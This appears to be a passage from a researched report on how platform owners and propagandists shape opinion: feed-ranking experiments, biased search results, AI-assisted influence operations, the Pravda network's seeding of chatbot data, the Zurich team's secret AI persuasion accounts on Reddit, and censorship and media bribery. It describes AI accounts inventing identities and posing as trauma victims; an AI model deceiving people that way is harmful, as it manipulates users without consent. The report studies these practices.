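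The table compares people who switched feeds with those who stayed on the feed they already used. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched to the algorithmic feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
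| Viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (uncertainty range 0.04 to 0.21). People's party identification and their feelings towards the other side did not change.

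This shift is more than three times the 0.034 standard deviations produced by eight weeks of covert steering by a chatbot. The uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap, and the chatbot experiment covered only one policy. But the comparison fits the idea that a feed can influence people more easily, because it shows them political content without waiting for them to raise the subject. About half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues examined were political.

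To learn what the algorithm promoted, the researchers gave volunteers a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was larger for news organisations, whose posts made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one.

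People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. Accounts that people follow also appear in the chronological feed, so those activists remained there after the algorithm was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that long-term users of the algorithmic feed already followed such accounts, which would explain why switching back to a chronological feed changed so little. The same thing may have happened in the Facebook and Instagram experiment, which only took an algorithm away from people who were used to it.

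The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they may react differently to what a feed shows them. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

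If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, an owner could bias a feed for a few weeks and then restore the old settings, and part of the effect would remain. Gauthier and colleagues did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, so nobody knows how long the remaining effect would last.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

A ranking system can also change how people feel about their political opponents. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that rearranged X feeds as people opened them. It used a language model to identify political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. In July and August 2024,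 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days, and the treatment groups saw altered feeds for the last seven.

In one experiment the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment it inserted such posts at random positions in the feed, raising exposure by 23%. The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did.

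Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each of these shifts equals roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. But that trend is slow, and the uncertainty ranges (0.2 to 4.1 degrees warmer, 0.2 to 4.8 degrees colder) almost include zero. The researchers did not check whether the shifts lasted. People also felt angrier or sadder while scrolling through the more hostile feeds, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

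About 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes it had not made. The altered feeds did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, though a larger study might have found small differences. An owner who made a feed more or less hostile might therefore lose few users and attract few complaints. The study does not show that feeling colder towards the other party changes how people vote.

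### The order of search results

The largest effects come from experiments on search engines. In work first published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked undecided voters to choose between candidates before and after reading search results ranked to favour one of them. Such results can shift the preferences of undecided voters by as much as 80% in some demographic groups, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication. In one experiment with more than 2,000 people from all 50 American states, only 8.6% noticed the bias, and they moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others did, though nobody is sure why.

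These percentages measure growth in the favoured candidate's support, not percentage points of the vote, so the shifts are smaller than they sound. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a standard version of the experiment with 208 people, in which this measure, called vote manipulation power, was 44.1%. If 50 people in 100 chose the candidate at first, about 72 would do so afterwards, a gain of 22 percentage points. That is still a large effect for about four minutes of searching and four clicks. Most of it came from people thinking less of the opponent, whose impression rating fell from 7.1 to 4.4, while the favoured candidate's hardly changed, from 7.1 to 6.9.

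The two candidates started with almost identical ratings, so participants probably knew little about either. Participants also had only one source of information and voted as soon as they had read it. Their situation was much more like looking up an obscure local race than choosing a president.

In the book-shopping experiment, by contrast, moving sponsored titles towards the top of a search page hardly changed what people chose. The results probably differ because the order of search results about a candidate determines which arguments people read before they vote, whereas a sponsored book looks much the same wherever it appears on the page.

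### What user-by-user experiments can miss

All these experiments compare people whose feed or search results changed with people whose did not, so they can't detect effects that both groups share. Suppose a platform starts to favour angry posts. Politicians notice and write angrier ones, journalists report the quarrels, and people across the country, including those who never open the app, become two points more hostile to the other party. If using the feed adds a further half a point, an experiment that gives some users a calmer feed will measure only that half a point.

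An experiment on a few thousand people also gives politicians and editors no reason to change their behaviour, because almost all of their audience still has the old feed. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the effects might extend to what media outlets cover if many people left Facebook at once.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems. Someone who gets a chronological feed still sees posts that friends discovered through the algorithm and shared, so the treatment and control groups are less different than they appear. Experiments that remove something may also miss effects that built up over years. The paper compares them to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week, then concluding from their unchanged fluency that the app had taught them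 nothing.

In a 2010 experiment on 61 million users, Facebook randomly varied messages encouraging people to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a friend had received it. A study that measured only the direct effect on recipients would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes.

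The same figures are a reason not to assume that the missing effects are large. The 340,000 extra votes equalled less than 0.6% of the people in the experiment, and the influence spread only between close friends. Encouragement to vote is also easier to pass on than a change of political opinion.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect individual experiments to underestimate effects in most cases, but accept that they can also overestimate them. Other people's reactions may weaken an effect as well as strengthen it. If a feed openly favoured one party, for example, the other might campaign harder or move its supporters to another platform.

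The Facebook deactivation study still leaves a wide range of possible effects. It ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations, in either direction, on how polarised people were over issues. If friends multiplied an effect of that size as much as they did in the voting experiment, it would grow to a little over 0.2, larger than the shift on X, while an effect of zero would stay at zero. Narrowing this range would take experiments that change the feeds of whole communities or networks of friends. Social media companies have long used such designs to test their own products, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, but the 2020 studies of Meta's platforms assigned people individually.

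### How outsiders detect changes to a feed

The evidence that platform owners can change what a whole country sees is much stronger than the evidence that they have done so for political gain. Meta's emergency settings are the clearest demonstration of this ability, since they seem to have cut untrustworthy news by about a quarter. Meta said the settings were meant to protect an election, and it later withdrew them. Bagchi and colleagues note that some employees said Meta withdrew them because it wanted to grow. That motive would be commercial, but an owner could use the same controls for political ends.

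The evidence about X is harder to interpret, because an experiment on users can measure a political tilt in the feed but not its cause. The algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, when Elon Musk owned the company, and Musk endorsed Trump a year later. But, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, an earlier study found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, well before Musk bought the company, already favoured right-wing content. The algorithm also strongly favours posts that attract reactions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. The conservative tilt could therefore be a by-product of weights chosen for commercial reasons, like the reply weight in the three-post example.

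Gauthier and colleagues found the tilt by collecting posts from users' own screens and comparing the two feeds. This method requires volunteers willing to install an extension (784 initially agreed) and a platform that still offers a chronological feed for comparison. X had published its source code a few months earlier, but the researchers still needed real feeds to measure what the algorithm did in practice.

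Bagchi and colleagues detected the effect of Facebook's changes from a sudden break in data on news views, which only Meta could supply and had not updated since 2022. They warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could temporarily adjust its ranking to look better. The academics who worked with Meta had the final say over what they published, but they depended on the company for access to its users and data.

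Both methods have been too slow for outsiders to confirm any slant before the election it was meant to affect. Bagchi and colleagues published their analysis nearly four years after the emergency measures began, and the results of the 2023 experiment on X appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Part of the delay is avoidable, because the software that Piccardi and colleagues built could classify and rearrange a feed in about three seconds. A permanent panel of volunteers running similar software could probably detect a large change within days, if it affected the kinds of posts the software looks for.

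## Machine-made propaganda and fake accounts

An actor that doesn't control a chatbot or a feed can still try to fill other people's platforms with its own material. In a covert influence operation, a government or company does this while hiding its role, usually through fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. AI has made parts of this work almost free, but most of the operations exposed so far seem to have reached few people.

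### Fabricated posts before AI

Governments could produce propaganda in enormous quantities before AI could write it. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district. The emails contained thousands of social media posts that government employees had written while posing as ordinary citizens. From these and other data, the researchers estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million posts a year.

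The posts rarely argued with the government's critics. Most praised the country, its revolutionary history or the Communist Party, and many appeared in bursts when protests seemed likely. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to distract people and change the subject. We can learn little about this tactic from experiments on how well AI argues, because posts can distract people without persuading them.

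Chinese officials seem to have kept the tactic and added AI to it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The user mentioned over 100 tactics, including flooding critical conversations with pro-government or irrelevant posts. The operators ran Chinese AI models on their own computers, but the effort still relied on at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

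### What AI makes cheap, and what it does not

Language models most obviously save propaganda operators work when they write in foreign languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT in Russian to write English posts and hide any sign of the operators' origin. An article on their website, which ChatGPT did not write, called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Investigators will find fewer clues of this kind as operators use language models for more of their writing.

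Images and video have also become cheap to make. In 2026 OpenAI banned users in China who had generated cartoons attacking American tariffs. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, which the company named "Stop News", that used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

Propagandists can also use AI to fake an audience's reaction. After police in Argentina arrested Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader, users in several countries used ChatGPT to write articles defending him and published them on Facebook pages posing as Argentinian news outlets. Other users in the same operation then generated comments on the articles. Few real people engaged, and a typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions.

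Keeping fake accounts online is harder than writing their posts. Platforms may demand a phone number or proof of identity, and they look for accounts that behave alike. In a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, by the operators' own count. ChatGPT had refused to help plan this campaign, which apparently went ahead without it. Some operators seem to buy existing accounts, which come with a history that a language model cannot quickly create for a new one. "Kenya Watchtower", a Facebook page that carried pro-Russian material, was originally called "Farmtown5".

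An account's follower count also limits how many people see its AI-written posts. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. More than 150,000 people saw one of them, on an account with over 600,000 followers, while 57 saw another, on an account with 827. Six posts are a small sample, but they all came from one prompt, so the accounts probably explain most of the difference in views.

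Operators also need readers to trust the source, and they often borrow that trust from real institutions. The Russian operation with the "Svetofor" mistake set up a think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Another operation published commentary in African news outlets by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. AI helped both operations, but their credibility came from the copied scholarship and the news outlets.

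### How investigators rate influence operations

Investigators can rarely tell whose mind an operation changed, so they often measure how far its material spreads. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines the scale's six categories.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Operations that OpenAI has rated |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Chinese campaign against American tariffs |
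| Two | It reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both | None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored higher than this |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Rybar (top end), International Burke Institute (low end) |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Pro-Rudnev campaign, "Manuel Godsin" articles (both low end) |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None of these |
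| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these |

Tadepalli's doubts about foreign influence operations rest partly on the first report's low scores. The later scores are a little higher, but the scale records where material spread rather than how many people read or believed it. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, while the pro-Rudnev campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. The campaign still scored higher than Rybar because regional news sites published some of its articles.

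*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the scale for a related reason. The scale suits operations meant to go viral, but some operators want their accounts to make friends and gain a community's trust. Anthropic reported one such operation in April 2025, a commercial service that used its model Claude to run fake personas for political clients. A persona with 50 close contacts might influence all of them without leaving Category One. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further and treats every count of posts, shares and followers as an intermediate measure. To establish an effect, investigators would have to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation.

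The published cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI can see operations that use its own models, but not those that run downloaded models on private computers. It also has a stake in some of the cases it reports. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is partly about a Chinese campaign that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and OpenAI depends on those data centres. Still, OpenAI reported that the campaign got little attention and did not seem to have shifted public opinion, which it probably would have left out if it wanted to exaggerate the threat.

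Fake accounts can also silence people without persuading anyone, an effect the Breakout Scale is badly suited to measuring. The ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described filing thousands of complaints to X about the dissident Hui Bo, and creating dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find those instead. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025 and that lookalikes appeared in searches, but it could not confirm that the operation was responsible.

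### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users, and the accounts ranked among its best persuaders. The team's paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), measures success in "deltas", which the forum's posters award to any comment that makes them reconsider. The researchers assigned each post to one of three versions of their system. The first saw only the post. The second also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's past comments. The third was a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts of each reply, and an AI judge chose the winner.

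Original posters gave a delta to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model. Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time. Personal data helped very little, as in the survey experiments.

The comparison with humans is less secure, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* also criticises the team for not controlling for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Deletions cut the data from 1,061 posts to 478. If the three groups were about equal in size and no deleted post would have earned a delta, the AI's average success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone are unlikely to explain the result.

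Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, which the forum's moderators had released. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an invented identity or personal experience. About 75% appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws, and 93% contained some disagreement with the post's author. Earlier studies had found that most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics earned deltas, so it is unclear how much the false identities contributed. They used a language model to label the comments, and it agreed closely with human reviewers on the category that they checked most thoroughly.

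The researchers had not asked anyone for consent. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. It also made formal legal demands of the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

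The team had told its ethics board that the AI would make arguments based on values, but then switched to personalised replies without seeking approval, according to the University of Melbourne's article. The team's university told 404 Media that its ethics committee's assessments were not legally binding, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly in future. The university formally warned the principal investigator but would not block publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that participants provide a service and must be told about the risks even when these are low.

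The team says a researcher checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, yet the team let accounts pose as victims of trauma. It also says no user voiced suspicion that the accounts were AI. Since users did not raise the alarm and a hostile operator would not need an ethics board, others could probably repeat the experiment without much difficulty.

### Planting stories for chatbots to find

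Propagandists don't need to win followers of their own if a chatbot repeats their claims to its users. A Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, known as Pravda or Portal Kombat, seems to be trying this. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce almost nothing original. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. Developers might include the network's articles in a chatbot's training text, or the chatbot might find them when it searches the web for an answer.

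Estimates of how often this works vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test a month later in which researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each several times from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though they identified it as disinformation.

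All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were replies to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and see little evidence of deliberate manipulation. But manipulation can also work through data voids. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some of them, and an operator can create a new one by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has yet covered. An article in Lawfare explains that once enough fringe sites have repeated a story, chatbots that summarise the web can reinforce it.

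This seems to have happened in Moldova. Someone fabricated a news report, with an AI-generated voice, in which the speaker of parliament, Igor Grosu, compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. About three weeks before Moldova's parliamentary election, Euronews (2025) reported a test in which six chatbots repeated the claim as fact and several linked to Pravda sites. Few users would have asked about it, but those who did probably had no other source at hand.

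Later tests still found a substantial error rate. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026, though not all of these claims came from the Pravda network. That July, NewsGuard and NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots clearly debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

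NPR also put the same questions to search engines, which were more likely than the chatbots to leave the falsehoods unchallenged. People who switch from search engines to chatbots may therefore be slightly safer from this kind of propaganda. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims.

Developers can easily keep known propaganda sites out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and believed they were the first to filter Russian propaganda in this way. Filtering a whole country's press is harder. NPR cites a study in *Nature* which found that chatbots described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls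 most of what its citizens publish may therefore influence foreign chatbots without planting anything.

### The warning about swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, final version 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of a further stage of automation, in which they expect groups of AI agents to infiltrate online communities, coordinate and fabricate a consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on their work to define a swarm as several AI agents that keep roughly stable identities, act on shared information, adjust to how people respond and pursue one goal with some independence. Accounts in an ordinary botnet might simply post the same slogan on a schedule. The components of swarms already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

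Tadepalli's point about attention applies here too, since nothing in the Chinese or Russian cases suggests that operators were short of material. China was already fabricating 448 million posts a year by hand, and the success of Rybar's six posts depended on who published them. If operators never lacked false content, producing it more cheaply should change little.

This reply is convincing about mass posting but less so about swarms. An operator with a few hundred staff can write millions of slogans but cannot hold a million patient conversations, remember what each person said and return to them the next week. Schroeder and colleagues worry about swarms doing that work, which might in time win the followers and trust that mass-produced text does not. The Zurich accounts give some support to this view, since they earned deltas without anyone publicly suspecting them. But they did not act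 as a swarm. They left 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so they almost never appeared together, and the experiment could not test whether several accounts that agree are more convincing than one.

### What low engagement cannot settle

Fake comments may mislead readers about majority opinion even if nobody replies to them. Suppose a local newspaper's story about a planned data centre attracts comments from 20 real people, 8 of whom oppose it. An operator then adds 30 fake comments against the plan, which raises apparent opposition from 40% to 76% (38 of 50 commenters). Someone who scrolls past might conclude that most of her neighbours object, even if she never clicks on anything and her own opinion stays the same. An investigator would find 30 comments with no likes and probably rate the operation Category One.

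Low engagement is therefore weak evidence about this effect, but a low number of views is much stronger evidence. In the campaign against Takaichi, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI examined had more than four views, so the videos could hardly have misled the Japanese public. But view counts can understate an operation's reach when its operators comment on other people's posts. The pro-Rudnev accounts left complaints under *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts about music, where the magazine's readers could see them, and those readers do not appear in any count of the operation's followers.

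The intended audience may also be small. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts posing as independent people, opposing American controls on chip exports and supporting Nvidia sales to China. Tadepalli, who describes the finding, doubts that a post from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind about export controls. He may be right, but politicians decide on those controls, and the accounts could have mattered if a few congressional staff mistook them for public opinion.

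In a separate case, conservative influencers published similar posts against a bill to review exports of advanced chips to America's adversaries. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* raises the possibility of a coordinated campaign to pressure Republicans in Congress. Neither case includes evidence that a politician changed position.

The threat reports do not measure what readers came to believe about other people's opinions, and neither did the Zurich team. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to read either a genuine comment section or one padded with fake comments, then asking what share of the community they think agrees with the comments. People might now discount anonymous comments because they expect bots. That would make it harder for an operator to fake a majority, but people would discount genuine comments too. This could help a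 government that only wants its citizens to be unsure how many others share their anger.

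## Censorship, shutdowns and the capture of media

A government with power over networks, platforms or newsrooms has less need to fake public opinion, because it can remove genuine messages, and people may never know what they missed.

How fast a government can control information depends on the method. It can cut off internet access within hours if the network operators obey. Censors or software filter continuously, deleting individual posts soon after they appear. Gaining control of a newspaper or television channel usually takes months or years of bargaining, lawsuits and pressure on the owners.

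### How much it matters who controls the news

The best evidence that control of the news changes votes comes from television channels that reached some places and not others for reasons unrelated to politics. Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies in about 20% of American towns carried it. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years because their cable companies had signed deals at different times. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences to compare how the Republican vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel, across a sample of 9,256 towns.

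DellaVigna and Kaplan found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in comparable towns without it. The two groups had shown no such difference in elections before the channel existed, so Fox News probably didn't just arrive in places that were already moving right. About 35% of households could watch it, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or roughly 200,000 votes. That is small beside the overall swing of 3.5 points, but DellaVigna and Kaplan think it probably decided the extremely close 2000 election.

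Estimates of how strongly Fox News persuaded its viewers depend on how viewers are counted. In one sample of cable towns, about 17% of people said they had watched it in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded a full half-hour of viewing in a week-long diary. Attributing the extra Republican votes to the larger audience gives a persuasion rate of 3% to 8%, and attributing them to the smaller one gives 11% to 28%.

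Fox News's effect on the vote was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competing sources weaken the influence of a slanted one. The effect had not faded by 2004. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used different data and found an effect of about the same size in 2000, which grew up to 2008 as the audience increased and the coverage became more conservative. A news channel can renew its effect every evening, while a single conversation with a chatbot loses more than half of its effect within a month. But Fox News took four years to move the vote by about half a percentage point in the towns it reached.

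The same kind of comparison showed much larger effects in Russia. During the parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) found that access to NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's persuasion rate for NTV is based on a much smaller estimate, 2.2 points.

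A lone independent channel probably has more influence when all its national rivals follow the government, which would fit the finding about competition between cable channels. The government's party, Unity, was also only a few months old, so few voters had a lasting attachment to it. In April 2001 Gazprom, a state-controlled gas company, took over NTV.

### Why Peru's spy chief paid most for television

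In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori and bribed judges, politicians and the media on his behalf. He kept receipts and videotaped the payments, which gave him a hold over the people he bribed. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to work out what he paid for control of each institution between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was to win Fujimori a third term.

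| Recipients | Typical payment per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 (a rough estimate) |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for each of the three best-paid | Over $3 million |

Montesinos's contract with Channel 2 gave him, for $500,000 a month, the right to review each day's news before it aired. The channel could show nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval. He told associates that he met the channels' owners at 12:30 every day to plan the evening news. After an opposition candidate held a press conference, Montesinos remarked, "No television channel aired the press conference. It never existed."

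McMillan and Zoido think Montesinos had to pay television owners so much partly because each owner had a strong bargaining position. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more votes for a majority and had 69 opposition members to choose from. He bribed 17, five of whom stayed in their own parties as informants. No opposition member could demand very much, because another would take the money. But any popular channel could expose the scheme on its own, so he had to bribe the owners of all the popular channels.

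Television, unlike judges and politicians, could also make an abuse common knowledge, so that everyone knew about it and knew that everyone else did too. Someone who learns of an abuse privately may be afraid to protest because she doesn't know whether anyone else will.

A simpler explanation for the prices is that channel owners were richer than judges and so needed larger bribes. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap, since the channels were heavily in debt, which probably made their owners easier to bribe. In any case, the bribes measure what Montesinos thought television was worth, and he may have overestimated its effect on voters.

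Bribery did not always work. In 1997 Channel 2 began reporting on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. The government stripped its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said that six months earlier he had refused $19 million for a veto over the news. The takeover set off demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned it. After the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held a hearing, Fujimori withdrew Peru from its jurisdiction. Seizing one channel damaged the government politically, and seizing all of them would have done far more damage.

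Montesinos did not bribe one small cable channel, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. The family that owned it also owned the newspaper *El Comercio* and valued its reputation highly. On 14 September 2000, less than four months after Fujimori's re-election, an opposition congressman played a leaked video at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman to switch sides. Channel N broadcast the video repeatedly, and the bribed channels soon showed it too despite Montesinos's threats, perhaps because too many people already knew about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

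The case suggests that suppressing a story is much harder than spreading one. Montesinos controlled what most Peruvians watched, but an outlet he thought harmless brought him down. Hiding a scandal of that size today would require the cooperation of several AI companies and social media platforms, and each could demand a high price for the same reason that Peru's television owners could. The owner of a single company or platform could promote a view without the others' help.

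### What Chinese censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts, who estimated how many posts the Chinese government fabricates, had earlier studied which posts it removes. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them and later checked whether each post was still there. Censors deleted about 13% of the posts, most within 24 hours.

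To find out what the censors were looking for, the researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion and the event behind each one. They then compared the share of posts that censors deleted during a burst with the share they deleted on the same topic at other times. The share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about events that could bring people together outside the government's control, such as protests or the arrest of an activist. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

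During bursts of posts about protests and similar events, the censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. Harsh criticism of the country's leaders did not make a post more likely to be deleted. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour that the iodine in salt would protect people from radiation led to panic buying in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but censors deleted many of the posts about it. King and colleagues conclude that the censors mainly want to prevent people from organising and largely tolerate complaints.

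The study could not count posts that websites blocked before publication, or posts that people were too afraid to write. Its data also predate Xi Jinping's leadership, which began in late 2012, and today's censors may be less tolerant of criticism.

China also blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and *The New York Times*. People can get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), software that hides which sites they visit. VPNs cost at most about $25 a month in the 2010s, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought them. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether price was the obstacle by giving a random selection of 1,800 university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of the students given access never used it, and almost none of the users spent time on blocked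 news sites.

The researchers also gave some of these students small rewards over four months for visiting Western news sites. The students kept reading the sites after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of those who had newly discovered the uncensored internet later paid to keep their access. The rewarded students became more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of its government, and were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre.

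This did not make them more likely to plan to protest, but more of them planned to leave for graduate school abroad. The news spread little to others. If one student learned of a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, but that the whole student population would become informed if all of them also received the encouragement.

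Censorship seems to have reduced the students' interest in foreign news as well as their access to it, since they did not know what they were missing. A censor can therefore tolerate gaps in the system as long as few people feel they have lost something. This helps explain why blocking popular apps is much riskier than blocking foreign newspapers.

### When cutting access provokes people and when it works

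On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered a block on major social media platforms that had missed a seven-day deadline to register, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Nepal orders ban on major social media platforms* (2025). Mass protests followed on 8 September, and 19 people died. The next day the government lifted the ban, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned after protesters set fire to the homes of leading politicians, according to Michigan Public's *Nepal's prime minister resigns after protests against corruption and social media ban* (2025). The ban had lasted five days, and the death toll had reached at least 29 when The Record published *Nepal lifts social media ban after deadly youth protests* (2025).

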